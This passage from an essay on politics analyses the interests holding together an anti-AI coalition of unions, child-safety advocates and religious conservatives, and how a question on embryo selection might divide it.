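In an earlier version of her guide, Gage defines left-wing "AI populists" by their concern with who has power, not by any theory of what AI is. She thinks most people are open to the technology but not to the wealth and political influence that come with it. Her description fits the unions in the coalition well. Hughes foresaw part of this in 2002, when he warned of "machine-smashing by the unemployed" if automation destroyed jobs and governments did not expand the welfare state. The economic conflict he described resembles the present one more closely than his biopolitical axis does.

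Economics explains less about Blackburn and Beck, who are not known for supporting redistribution. Concern for children's safety is a better explanation for some conservatives. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, spoke at the Assembly and wants Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. Parents can support her without having an opinion about superintelligence or human nature.

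Different things would probably satisfy each group. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, praised an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data and gives teachers more information about how the technology works. Her union might accept much more AI under similar agreements. Safe chatbots and secure jobs probably would not satisfy Toscano, because he objects to machines replacing people in family life. His objection belongs to the tradition of Kass, and the enhancement debates explain religious conservatives like him better than they explain the rest of the coalition.

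The coalition has held together partly because nobody has asked it to take a position on enhancement. If Congress considered a ban on selecting embryos for intelligence, Allen would presumably support it and Yudkowsky would oppose it. The teachers' union might reasonably question whether the ban had anything to do with AI.
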